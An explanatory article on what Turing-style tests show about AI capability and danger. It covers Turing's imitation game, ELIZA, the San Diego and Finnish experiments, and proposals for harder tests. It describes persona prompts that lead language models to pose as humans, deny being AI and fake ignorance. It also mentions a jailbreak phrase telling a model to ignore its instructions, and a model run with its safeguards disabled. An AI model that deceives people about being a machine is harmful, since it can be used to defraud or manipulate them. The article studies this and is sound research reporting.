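# Whether passing a Turing-style test is informative about AI capability and danger

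## What a Turing-style test is and what a pass is supposed to show

In a Turing-style test, a judge compares a machine with a human by asking questions or setting tasks of the judge's choice. The machine passes if the judge takes it for a human or finds that it does as well as one. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the first such test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think. For decades no program did convincingly well, but since 2025 some large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of human writing, have passed short conversational tests with ordinary people as judges. Commentators cite these passes as evidence of how capable AI systems have become, and sometimes of how dangerous they are.

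### The imitation game

Turing began with a parlour game for three people. A man and a woman sit apart from a judge, who knows them only as X and Y and exchanges typewritten messages with them so that their voices don't reveal who they are. The judge then has to say which is which. The man tries to mislead the judge, and may lie about things like the length of his hair, while the woman tries to help. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, though saying that she is the woman doesn't help, because the man can say the same.

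Turing then replaced the man with a machine. Some readers have concluded that the machine must pretend to be a woman. Jack Copeland, in his 2004 introduction to Turing's paper, finds this unlikely because the machine's opponent is a man later in the paper, and in a 1952 radio discussion Turing spoke of a machine that pretends to be a man. In the version generally known today, which follows Copeland's reading, a machine and a human both present themselves as human.

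The judge may ask about nearly anything. Turing thought the question-and-answer method suited "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", and his sample questions cover a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, an addition and a chess problem. The judge may not demand practical demonstrations, so lacking a body doesn't put a machine at a disadvantage. The machine may also hide its strengths. In Turing's sample dialogue, the answerer takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing later explains that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because accuracy would give it away.

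To pass, a machine must imitate human weaknesses as well as human abilities. Turing accepted that a machine might therefore think but still fail, because it thinks very differently from a person. He considered doing well in the imitation game a sufficient sign of thinking, but not a necessary one.

Turing also described a game with only one hidden player. He compared it to a viva voce, an oral examination that tests whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it by rote. In the 1952 discussion, the members of a jury each question a single player, who may be a human or a machine. According to the entry on the test in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing saw that jurors who feared the embarrassment of being fooled might answer "machine" every time without thinking. A judge who faces both players at once and must name one of them as the human cannot do this.

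Researchers still use both two-party and three-party tests. In a two-party test, the judge talks to one witness and says whether it is human or machine. In a three-party test, the judge talks to a human witness and a machine witness, who both try to convince the judge that they are human, and must pick the human. The win rate is the share of three-party games in which the judge picks the machine. If judges guessed at random, the machine's win rate would be 50%.

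### The criterion and the prediction

Turing's criterion compares two error rates. Judges play the man-and-woman game many times, then play it again with a machine in the man's place. The machine does well if the judges go wrong as often as before. The required rate can't be known in advance because it depends on how often the men fool the judges. If men do so in 40% of games, the machine must fool the judges in about 40% too. Copeland points out that this makes the man-and-woman game part of the scoring, although Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges dismissed it as a red herring.

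The figures people usually quote come from a prediction Turing makes several pages later. He predicts that in about fifty years, computers with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage (some 125 megabytes) will play so well that an average judge will have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. In a three-party test where the judge must choose, this means the machine would win at least 30% of the time.

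Many people have since treated this forecast as the pass mark. Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah, who have organised tests of this kind, defend the practice in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (2015). They concede that the sentence reads like a prediction, but because it is the only place where Turing attached numbers to the game, they count a machine as passing when judges fail to identify it in at least 30% of five-minute conversations. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman passed by that rule in 2014. They can also point to Turing's 1952 remark that the machine must fool "a considerable portion" of a jury of non-experts, which sounds like less than half.

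The case against treating five minutes and 70% as the pass mark is stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Turing Test* distinguishes the test, in which the length of the conversation and the percentage can be adjusted, from the forecast, which fixes both. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. Turing's own dates also support it. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts that he said in 1952 that at least 100 years would pass before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. If five minutes and 70% were the pass mark, he had moved his forecast from about 2000 to 2052 or later within two years. He may have changed his mind, but it is simpler to suppose that he had two levels of performance in mind and that the forecast for 2000 described the lower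 one.

### ELIZA and the ELIZA effect

ELIZA, the first program to show how easily people see a mind in a machine, was never a serious candidate for the test. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built it between 1964 and 1966. He named it after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller who learns to speak like a lady in George Bernard Shaw's play *Pygmalion*, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World’s First Chatbot*. Weizenbaum (1966), *ELIZA*, describes a simple mechanism. The program finds a keyword in the user's sentence, which triggers a rule that cuts the sentence into pieces, and another rule builds a reply from them. With a script called DOCTOR, which imitates a psychotherapist, the program might turn a complaint about a job into a question about how long the job has been a trouble, although it holds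 no information about jobs or trouble.

Some users nevertheless believed that ELIZA understood them, and asked to be alone with it. At a meeting in London in October 2025, the computer scientist Alan Kay, a friend of Weizenbaum's, recalled Weizenbaum's shock that very short exposures to so simple a program could have this effect on normal people (*Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, Communications of the ACM). Researchers now call the tendency to credit simple programs with understanding the ELIZA effect. Specialists were susceptible too. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that Weizenbaum wanted to study how people come to mistake such a program for an intelligent one, and did not intend to build an AI. But a copy that Bernie Cosell wrote in Lisp, the favoured programming language of AI researchers, spread over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and the field adopted ELIZA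 as an early piece of artificial intelligence.

Peter Millican, a philosopher at Oxford, told the London meeting that ELIZA somewhat undermines the Turing test, because deceiving people turned out to be much easier than anyone had thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this objection by noting that the people who confided in ELIZA were not testing it. A judge in Turing's game knows that one of the two players is a machine and is trying to identify it, and the machine has to avoid detection over many games.

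Experiments partly support this reply. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that when researchers at the university put ELIZA through a three-party test, judges picked it as the human in about 23% of games. That is far below chance, so suspicion and a human witness for comparison do protect most judges. Still, judges chose a keyword program from the 1960s over a real person in nearly one game in four. A pass mark of 30% is only about seven points higher, which is a good reason not to be impressed by a machine that just clears it.

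### Three versions of the test

Most of the passes reported in the news come from tests in which the judges are students or paid online participants, who chat for a few minutes and then decide who is human. The experimenters usually give the model a persona prompt, which is instructions describing a human character and writing style to imitate.

An expert-judge test is much longer, and its judges know how AI systems fail. They can return to an earlier answer an hour later, or set the kind of problem that similar models have failed. This is closer to the unrestricted questioning that Turing discussed on the radio, although he wanted a jury without expertise in machines.

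In a hiring test, the machine applies for a remote job in place of a human applicant and goes through the employer's forms, exercises and interviews. A work trial can follow, in which the machine does paid or realistic work and somebody judges the output by the standard set for people. At that stage, the quality of the work matters more than whether the machine seems human.

In another variant, Wellyanto and colleagues had a language model impersonate one of them to that person's friends and colleagues, who picked the real person in 13 of 20 games. With so few games, that result can't be distinguished from guessing. Any of these tests can lead to a headline saying that AI has passed the Turing test, but a five-minute chat about television doesn't show whether a machine can keep a set of accounts for a month.

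### Capability, danger and the strength of evidence

People use a pass to support claims about both capability and danger. Capability is what a system can do when it is well instructed and equipped. Danger is the harm it could cause, through misuse or its own behaviour. Good safeguards may make a very capable system less dangerous, and a system that can do little except sound human may be all a fraudster needs.

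The San Diego researchers have made modest claims about both capability and danger. Benjamin Bergen, a cognitive scientist, makes a narrow claim about capability in the UC San Diego release. He says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", since the models won by making the mistakes a person would make, not by displaying knowledge. On danger, his co-author Cameron Jones says the test is a game about lying for the models, and that they seem to be very good at it. Bergen adds that plenty of people would like bots that can persuade others to give up their social security numbers or vote for a particular party.

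Some commentators conflate the two. Warwick and Shah describe a chain of reasoning in which a pass means human-level intelligence, which leads to machines that design ever better machines, and then to humanity losing control. They reject the first step, arguing that a pass shows only that a machine can keep up its own version of human conversation for a short time. This is surely right for the five-minute tests they organised, but it does not settle what a much longer test would show. It also does not address Jones's worry, because a machine can deceive people profitably without being anywhere near human-level intelligence.

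Philosophers have mostly argued about whether a pass could prove that a machine thinks. In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy imagined a machine that stores a suitable reply to every possible conversation of a given length. It would pass by looking up its replies, presumably without thinking. Copeland answers that such a machine could not exist in the actual world, because nobody can store a table of that size or search it in a reasonable time, and that Turing needed his criterion to hold only in the actual world. The objection is also much weaker if a pass counts as evidence rather than proof, as in the "inductive" reading associated with the philosopher James Moor. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* notes that any reading escapes the objection if it does not make playing the imitation game well logically sufficient for intelligence.

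Evidence comes in degrees, and the likelihood ratio measures them. It states how much more probable a result is if a claim is true than if the claim is false:

likelihood ratio = P(result, if the claim is true) ÷ P(result, if the claim is false)

The odds on the claim after the result equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the odds don't change, so the result is uninformative about the claim.

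Suppose a woman orders dinner in fluent French, and a colleague at the table wonders whether she speaks the language. If 95 in 100 French speakers could order like that, but only 5 in 100 non-speakers could, a speaker is 19 times as likely to manage it. If the colleague had put the chance that she speaks French at 20% beforehand, it is now about 83%. But suppose she has spent the week rehearsing this order from a phrasebook. With that much practice, perhaps 80 in 100 non-speakers could do it, so the ratio drops from 19 to about 1.2, and the same order raises the chance only from 20% to 23%.

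*The flawed Turing test* applies this thought to machines. If an AI built to track rats across a city turned out to pass a Turing test, the result would be astonishing and very informative. The essay predicts that the first machines to pass will instead be ones designed to do so. A persona prompt is also preparation for the test, so a pass with one is weaker evidence of general intelligence than the same pass without it.

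Failing the test is often only weak evidence that a machine lacks intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie. Any judge could expose it by asking whether it is a machine, however intelligent it was. The strength of the evidence also depends on the claim. Fooling judges for five minutes is strong evidence that a model can fool similar people for five minutes on another day. It is much weaker evidence that the model can hold down an office job, and it may be almost no evidence about whether the model could break into a company's computers.

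## How language models passed with ordinary judges

Language models first did well in two-party tests. In *Human or Not?*, an online game from 2023, more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model and then guessed which it was. Wellyanto and colleagues report that players guessed correctly in 68% of games overall, but in only 60% of games against a model. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with five-minute conversations. Judges took GPT-4, a model made by OpenAI, for a human 54% of the time and ELIZA 22%. They judged real people to be human more often than either program.

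Such figures are hard to interpret, because a two-party judge has no human witness for comparison and can give the same answer every time. A 54% score in such a test also differs from a 54% win rate, because no judge had to choose the machine over a real person. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) removed both problems by making judges choose between a person and a machine. They released a preprint in March 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in May 2026 with an additional, longer experiment. Most claims that AI has passed the Turing test go back to this paper.

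### The San Diego experiments

Jones and Bergen ran the same five-minute test on two groups. The first was 126 psychology students at UC San Diego, who took part for course credit. The second was 158 people with an average age of 39, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played eight rounds, four as judge and four as human witness.

The judge saw a split screen that looked like an ordinary messaging app, with one witness in each half. The judge wrote first. Everyone sent one message at a time, of at most 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies in proportion to their length so that speed wouldn't give it away. When time ran out, or earlier if the judge was ready, the judge chose the witness they thought was human, rated their confidence and wrote down a reason. The median conversation had eight messages, so a judge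 typically saw about four replies from each witness.

The study tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 (the 405-billion-parameter version) as machine witnesses, each with and without a persona prompt. It also tested an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, without a persona prompt, and ELIZA, a keyword program, as a check on the judges. If the judges couldn't tell ELIZA from a person, their failure to identify a better machine would mean little. The win rates over 1,023 games were as follows.

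| Machine witness | Students | Online participants | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 had a persona prompt, judges in both groups picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person, by far more than luck could explain. Online participants also picked Llama with a persona prompt more often than the real person, while students picked the two roughly equally often. Without the persona prompt, students identified both models as AI at a rate well above chance, and GPT-4.5 did not do reliably better than ELIZA in either group.

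The students were more accurate than the online participants in judging all six machines. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could draw on what they shared with their fellow students, such as the latest slang or where to eat lunch on campus. The students also asked more questions about logic and mathematics, while the online participants more often asked about emotions or tried to get the witness to say something taboo. But the choice of questions can't fully explain the difference, because the students were more accurate with nearly every kind of question. Even so, they picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student more than two-thirds of the time.

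Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new participants from Prolific and a 15-minute limit, and nobody could end a game early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used its newer model, GPT-5, with the same persona prompt. Across 396 games, GPT-5 won 59% of the games it played, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. The median conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as in the five-minute test, but judges still couldn't reliably tell the person from GPT-5 or Llama.

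The extra time may have helped the judges a little. Llama and ELIZA both won less often in the 15-minute games than in the five-minute games, where their win rates against judges from the same website were 65% and 27%. But Llama's drop is small enough to be due to chance, and judges who exchanged more messages in the 15-minute games were no more accurate than the rest.

### The persona prompt

Even the models without a persona had plenty of help. Their prompt set the task, which was to convince the judge in a Turing test that they were human. It also included the instructions that the human participants had read, a description of the interface, news from after the models' training ended, and facts that any participant would know, such as the pay for the study or the psychology courses on offer that term.

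The persona prompt added instructions to play an introverted 19-year-old who knows internet culture, uses slang, writes tersely and doesn't know very much. Chatbots usually write complete, polite and well-informed answers, and people have learnt to expect this, so a witness who dismisses a chemistry question in four lower-case words doesn't fit the expectation. These instructions raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 percentage points and Llama's by 18.

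Jones and Bergen tried five prompts and seven language models in an exploratory study and kept the best combinations. They then tested these combinations in fresh games, so a lucky run in the exploratory study can't have inflated the 73%. But the 73% came from a well-chosen pairing of model and prompt in early 2025, and an arbitrary pairing might do much worse. Jones says in the UC San Diego release, however, that it is "relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans".

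### What the judges asked

The San Diego judges mostly made small talk and seldom asked the kind of question Turing had imagined. In 61% of games they asked about things like the witness's day or job, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences (a game could count in several categories). In 19% they asked whether the witness was human. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and in 13% they checked whether the witness knew about its surroundings, such as the weather or the look of the game's screen.

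Judges were right most often when they typed something odd, such as nonsense, or tried a jailbreak, which is a message meant to make a model drop its instructions (the classic one tells it to ignore everything it was told before). Few judges tried either. Jones and Bergen point out that these tactics may not explain the higher accuracy, since people who think of them may be better judges anyway. Questions about the weather and human experiences worked worst. A model was trained on many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so it can easily produce similar ones.

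Judges mostly gave reasons related to the witness's manner. They cited writing style, including typos and word choice, in 27% of verdicts and the flow of the conversation in 23%. Many could offer only a gut feeling. Judges were most often correct when they cited how directly a witness dealt with questions or whether the witness lacked some knowledge. One judge correctly identified the human because that person didn't know something any AI should know. Imitating human ignorance is therefore one of the harder things for a modern language model to get right, which helps explain why the persona prompt included instructions to do so.

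Knowledge of language models, frequent chatbot use and age did not predict judges' accuracy in any of the experiments. Judges who mistook ELIZA for a human often did so because the clumsy 1960s program didn't match their idea of AI, which they had formed from helpful modern chatbots. Some picked it because it seemed sarcastic, or because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

### Objections to calling it a pass

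Some readers of the preprint *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* disputed its title. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people write about risks from AI, thought it was too early to say that AI had passed. The published version answers several possible reasons for that view.

One objection is that the models passed because of a persona prompt that people wrote. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions. Somebody wrote ELIZA's rules as well, and a language model with no prompt would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model, which would then pass without a prompt. This is a good answer to the question of whether a machine passed. However, Jones and Bergen concede that the models failed when they knew the goal but had to work out for themselves how to seem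 human, which matters for what a pass implies about a model's abilities.

Another objection is that the models won through superficial tricks of grammar and vocabulary. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that the judges often cited style in their reasons, which gives the objection some support. They reply that in a three-party test a machine must, about half the time, seem more human than the particular person it is up against. Models might therefore fail for superficial reasons, but "they cannot succeed on the basis of these tricks alone".

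The reply goes too far. A machine does need to hold a sensible conversation to have a chance of passing, and slang would not rescue one that talked nonsense. But when both witnesses converse sensibly, a judge who has to choose between them will look for some other difference, and something as superficial as a missing comma may decide the verdict.

If the aim is to be indistinguishable from a human, GPT-4.5's score of 73% looks like a failure, because something in its messages led judges to prefer it. If the judges had reversed every verdict in those games, they would have been right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen respond that real people also differ in how human they seem to strangers, so a machine can seem more human than most of them, just as it might write better poems than most of them. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well if they too had been told to play an introverted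 19-year-old. The judges got no feedback after their games, so they couldn't have learnt that their instincts were misleading them.

The judges were ordinary people with no special knowledge of AI, and nobody rewarded them for being right. Jones and Bergen say that expert judges, higher stakes or practice might change the result, and that tests lasting an hour or more would be more demanding.

### A test in Finnish

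A later experiment is relevant to both the prompt and the tricks. In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen ran a three-party test in Finland, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026). Before collecting data, they registered the prediction that judges would identify the machine more often than chance. They expected this because models learn from far less Finnish than English, everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written standard that fills books and official websites, and Finns use AI more than most Europeans.

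They also wanted to keep their own skill out of the prompt, so they described the experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it for a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator. It produced a page of instructions for playing a Finn aged 18 to 35 who is used to typing quickly on a phone. The imitator was to seem ordinary rather than clever or helpful, and to answer briefly, with the odd incomplete sentence or small inconsistency. It was also to forget details, dodge some questions, deny being an AI, and avoid lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly agreement. This persona closely resembles the San Diego one, although this time a model wrote it. By late 2025 or early 2026, a model could evidently describe what makes a witness seem human, at least when asked directly. In the earlier experiment, GPT-4.5 had not managed to behave that way when given only the goal.

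Thirty-six judges completed the test. Each typed a question, saw two answers side by side, picked the one they thought came from the human and explained why. They did this at least three times before giving a final verdict. There was no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Seventeen final verdicts were right and 16 were wrong. Segersven and Henttonen counted the other three as undecided because those judges had said they were unsure. ChatGPT 5.2 passed by the criterion the two researchers had set in advance.

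With only 33 decided verdicts, the true rate of correct answers could plausibly lie anywhere between about a third and two-thirds, so the test could easily have missed a modest ability to spot the machine. Segersven and Henttonen's software also gave the model the length of the human's answer, with an instruction to match it. They did this to stop judges from relying on length alone, but they accept that it may have made the imitation easier.

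The evidence the judges relied on is more revealing than the score. Segersven and Henttonen sorted all 178 question rounds by the kind of evidence the judge used. When judges relied on language (slang, grammar, spelling and typos), wrong answers exceeded right ones by 35 percentage points. Right answers exceeded wrong ones by 14 points when judges relied on signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, and by 29 points when they probed for known features of language models. However, judges tried this last approach in only 24 rounds, and the result could be chance.

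In 23 rounds, the judges said that colloquial Finnish had convinced them they were reading a human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided in the rest. One judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. The human said to start exercising earlier and to buy Bitcoin on turning 18. The machine said not to worry so much about what people think, and it used a colloquial verb form and left out a comma. The judge took the machine for the human because of the verb form and the missing comma.

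In earlier imitation games, where one group of people tried to pass as members of another, language had been the most reliable way to catch an impostor. An outsider could learn the facts about a community but would get its speech slightly wrong. Judges who use the same approach on language models are looking for mistakes in what the models do best. Tricks of style won most of the 23 rounds in the Finnish result, which is therefore strong evidence against the claim that they can't win a three-party game.

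Segersven and Henttonen cite a test that used the same approach among rock climbers. The language model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

### Tests in which judges found the machine

Jones and Bergen cite two other three-party tests that had the opposite outcome, with judges identifying the machine more than 90% of the time. Restrepo Echavarría ran one, and Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues ran the other. Temtsin's group thought that earlier studies claiming a pass had not faithfully followed Turing's instructions, and tried to follow them with GPT-4-Turbo.

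Jones and Bergen attribute the difference to older models. That is probably part of it, but judging by their own figures, the prompt seems to matter at least as much. GPT-4o is newer than GPT-4-Turbo, yet the San Diego judges identified it as the machine in 79% of games when it had no persona prompt. In earlier two-party tests, which Jones and Bergen also report, judges took GPT-4o with a persona prompt for a human 77% of the time. The two formats aren't strictly comparable, but the change of format alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. A detection rate above 90% for an older model is therefore not very surprising if its prompt did little to disguise it, and it doesn't contradict the later passes.

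*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino et al., *Nature Human Behaviour*, 26 October 2026) mostly reports another kind of experiment, but it also includes a live test in which judges questioned a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo through a phone app. The judges were right every time. According to the preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, the model gave itself away in several ways. It sometimes said it was an AI program when it declined a question about politics or violence. It also struggled to express human values and emotions, and discussed chemistry and physics more easily than most people can. The people were typing on phones, and the model's answers differed from theirs in length and timing despite artificial delays and word limits.

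Some of these giveaways come from safety training and have little to do with how well a model can converse. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second version of the experiment using Llama 3 70B with its safeguards disabled. Over 188 games, the 28 judges were no longer always right, although their accuracy rose as the conversations got longer. When a machine fails a Turing-style test, it therefore matters whether it was trying to pass, because a model that admits to being a machine might have been able to do better.

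### Judging without asking questions

The *Nature Human Behaviour* study included 72,191 tests, far more than the other studies, but in nearly all of them the judges asked no questions. The researchers collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, then showed them to 1,916 human judges, who said whether a human or a machine had produced each one. Three of the tasks used language: captioning an image, giving the first word that comes to mind, and holding a conversation. The others were naming the main colour of a picture, listing the objects in it, and predicting where a person's eyes would move across it.

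Zhang and colleagues summarise each task with a score they call imitation detectability:

detectability = ½ × (share of human answers judged human + share of machine answers judged machine)

Judges were only a little better than chance at telling humans from machines. A score of 1 means that judges are always right, and 0.5 is what they would get by guessing. For conversations, they labelled 66% of the human contributions correctly but only 47% of the machine ones, so the score is about 0.57. Captions also scored 0.57, word associations scored 0.53, and the vision tasks gave similar figures.

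The judges in these 72,191 games read finished conversations about films or sport, so they couldn't follow up a suspicious answer as a judge in Turing's game could. The judges in the live test could, and they made no mistakes against GPT-3.5-Turbo. The models in the 72,191 games also range from GPT-3 and an older chatbot called BlenderBot to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7.

Seeming human to a judge who only observes has little to do with being good at the task, so BlenderBot's success should be interpreted with caution. In the preprint, judges rated its side of conversations between two machines as human 67% of the time, compared with 64% for conversations between two people. ChatGPT-3.5, a more capable system by almost any other measure, was slightly worse at passing. In captioning, GIT scored higher than BLIP on the standard measures of quality, but judges more often mistook BLIP for a person.

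The study also used simple classifiers as judges. These programs learn from labelled examples to sort text into human and machine, and they did much better than people on captions and word associations. They had seen far more labelled examples than any person in the study, and when the study cut their training to match what people received, they lost some of their lead, including all of it on captions. Still, the answers clearly contained differences that a program could detect but most people didn't notice.

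### How newer models have done

Most of these results are for models that their makers have since replaced. The newest model tested in the three-party experiments above is ChatGPT 5.2, in the Finnish experiment. None of these experiments used a model from the second half of 2026.

Other experiments from 2026 changed the format. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models met in group discussions, where everybody was both judge and witness. The people sometimes mistook models for humans but also made other unexpected errors, so no clear boundary emerged in either direction. Speech is still harder for machines than text, so passing a written test doesn't mean a system would pass in a phone call. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of systems that listen and talk, people classified 73% of spoken dialogues correctly, and 84% of those between a person and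 a machine.

More recent models have also been tested as judges. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gave language models pairs of written dialogues and asked which one was between two humans. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer and larger models generally did better. Models did badly at judging speech. The nine tested in *Human or Machine?* were right 45% of the time on average, far below the human judges.

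The San Diego results don't show that newer models make better witnesses. With the same persona prompt and judges from the same website, GPT-4.5 won 76% of its five-minute games and its successor GPT-5 won 59% of its 15-minute games. The longer games may explain the difference. GPT-5 may also have been worse at playing a bored teenager, a skill OpenAI had little reason to improve.

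## Choosing judges, human witnesses and length for a harder test

In most of the tests described so far, the judges knew little about AI, gained nothing by being right and spent much of their time on small talk. To make the test harder, an organiser can change who the judges and human witnesses are, how long the conversations last, what the judges may ask and what each side earns by succeeding. Three published designs change several of these at once.

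### Three demanding designs

The first comes from Metaculus, a website where users forecast when events will happen. *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) defines a long test as one in which the machine talks to the judges for at least two hours. In an informed test, every judge and human witness has expert knowledge of current AI and how it fails. In an adversarial test, the judges do their best to expose the machine and the witnesses do their best to show that they are human. The judges and witnesses form one team, which loses if the machine passes.

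The pass mark is low for such a strict test. At least half of the judges must rate the machine as more human than at least 20% of the human witnesses. With five witnesses, that means only one of them, so the machine passes if no more than half the judges pick it as the most likely machine. A judge guessing at random among the six players would pick it 17% of the time, so the judges could identify it three times as often as chance and it would still pass.

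The second design is meant to settle a bet that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor in 2002. Kurzweil bet that a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) gives the stake as $20,000, which goes to the winner's chosen charity. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each interview the machine and three human witnesses by text, for two hours per interview. Each judge then labels every candidate as human or machine and ranks the four from least to most human. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or beat those of at least two witnesses. Kurzweil and Kapor each have a seat on the committee that picks the judges, and a third member holds a middle position. The rules don't require anyone to know about AI.

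Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist who built some of the first programs to match human specialists, wanted to test depth instead of breadth. He thought the ordinary test mainly examines how much a machine knows about human life and makes the judge combine many kinds of ability into one verdict. *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 2003) proposes a judge and a human witness who both belong to the US National Academies and work in the same field, such as astrophysics. The judge sets problems and asks for explanations and theories, as one would with a colleague. The organisers may confine the conversation to the field's technical jargon, so that a poor grasp of everyday language doesn't decide the result. They repeat the game in three fields, and the machine succeeds if the judge in any one of them can't reliably tell it from the academician.

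In October 2025, the central estimate of 175 forecasters on Metaculus was that an AI would first pass the long, informed, adversarial test in May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. On the same site, 525 forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning his bet in Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020). The May 2029 estimate implies only slightly better than even odds of a pass by the end of that year, so forecasters apparently think the bet's rules are easier to satisfy. That would make sense if expert judges make a test harder to pass, although different people may have answered the two questions.

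### Who should judge

The great advantage of ordinary judges is that their verdicts apply to the people a bot would meet online. These judges are also easy to recruit by the hundred. Experts are worth using only if they catch machines that other people miss, and the evidence on this is mixed.

In the San Diego experiments, judges who said they knew a lot about language models did no better than the rest. In an earlier study by the same researchers, though, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), accuracy rose with knowledge of language models and with the number of games a judge had played. The link with games played suggests that practice helps, but people who were good at the game may have played more of it.

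Studies of readers suggest more clearly that experience helps. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, in *TURING*, asked 214 people to sort 500 texts in ten genres into human and machine writing, and they were right about 59% of the time. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, recruited readers with much more practice. The majority vote of five such readers was right on 299 of 300 articles, even though some had been rewritten to disguise them. An article gives a reader far more text than a chat message does, so judges with the same experience might do worse in conversation.

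Knowing the subject seems to help less than knowing how models write. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained GPT-3 further on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions, then showed people each of Dennett's answers alongside four from the model. Specialists in Dennett's work picked the real answer 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and the roughly 80% the researchers had expected. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the specialists.

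Judges also need to unlearn bad habits. Half of the judges in the Finnish test started by looking at language, the approach that misled them most. Segersven and Henttonen found that relying on memories, tastes and other signs of a personal self worked better, but judges who did so at some point ended up less confident. Practice games with feedback might correct this, though some researchers avoid practised judges. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), which compares human and AI judges, 3,824 people gave one verdict each. This suits measuring the general public, but a harder test needs judges who have already practised and learnt from their mistakes.

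### Programs as judges

A program can judge thousands of conversations cheaply. *Inverse Turing Bench* tested programs as judges on conversations from the San Diego experiments. The original judges had been right in 55% of the selected games. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, was right in 89%, well ahead of the best language models used as judges.

Detectors and language models have different weaknesses. GPTZero detects statistical patterns typical of language models, so it was right only 59% of the time against ELIZA, which is not a language model. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 caught ELIZA every time. But the persona prompt cut Opus's accuracy from 96% to 59% and GPT-5.5's from 93% to 58%, while GPTZero's hardly changed. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on a wide range of texts. The best of them, Pangram, almost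 never labelled human text as AI or AI text as human, and this largely held on passages of under 50 words.

AI judges have performed poorly in other tests. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) describes an October 2026 study in which seven chatbots acted as judges and identified only three AI participants across 98 tests. Unless very few participants were AI, the chatbots must have answered "human" almost by default. Several of the nine models in *Human or Machine?* had the same bias when judging spoken dialogue, and even the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right only 63% of the time. AI examiners also did worse than people in the group discussions in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*.

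A judge who must choose between two conversations can't answer "human" to both, which may be one reason models did better as judges in *Inverse Turing Bench*. Its best judges were also newer than the models they judged, and may have been trained on those models' writing.

Most of these programs read finished conversations and can't ask questions, a limit that *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) points out. They therefore work best as a second opinion on the transcripts, after human judges have asked the questions.

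### Who the human witnesses should be

The human witness matters as much as the judge. A bored witness who gives two-word answers makes it easier for the machine to pass. One visitor to the public version of the San Diego test found it surprisingly hard to convince people that they were human. Witnesses who know how models fail can do better by volunteering answers that models rarely give.

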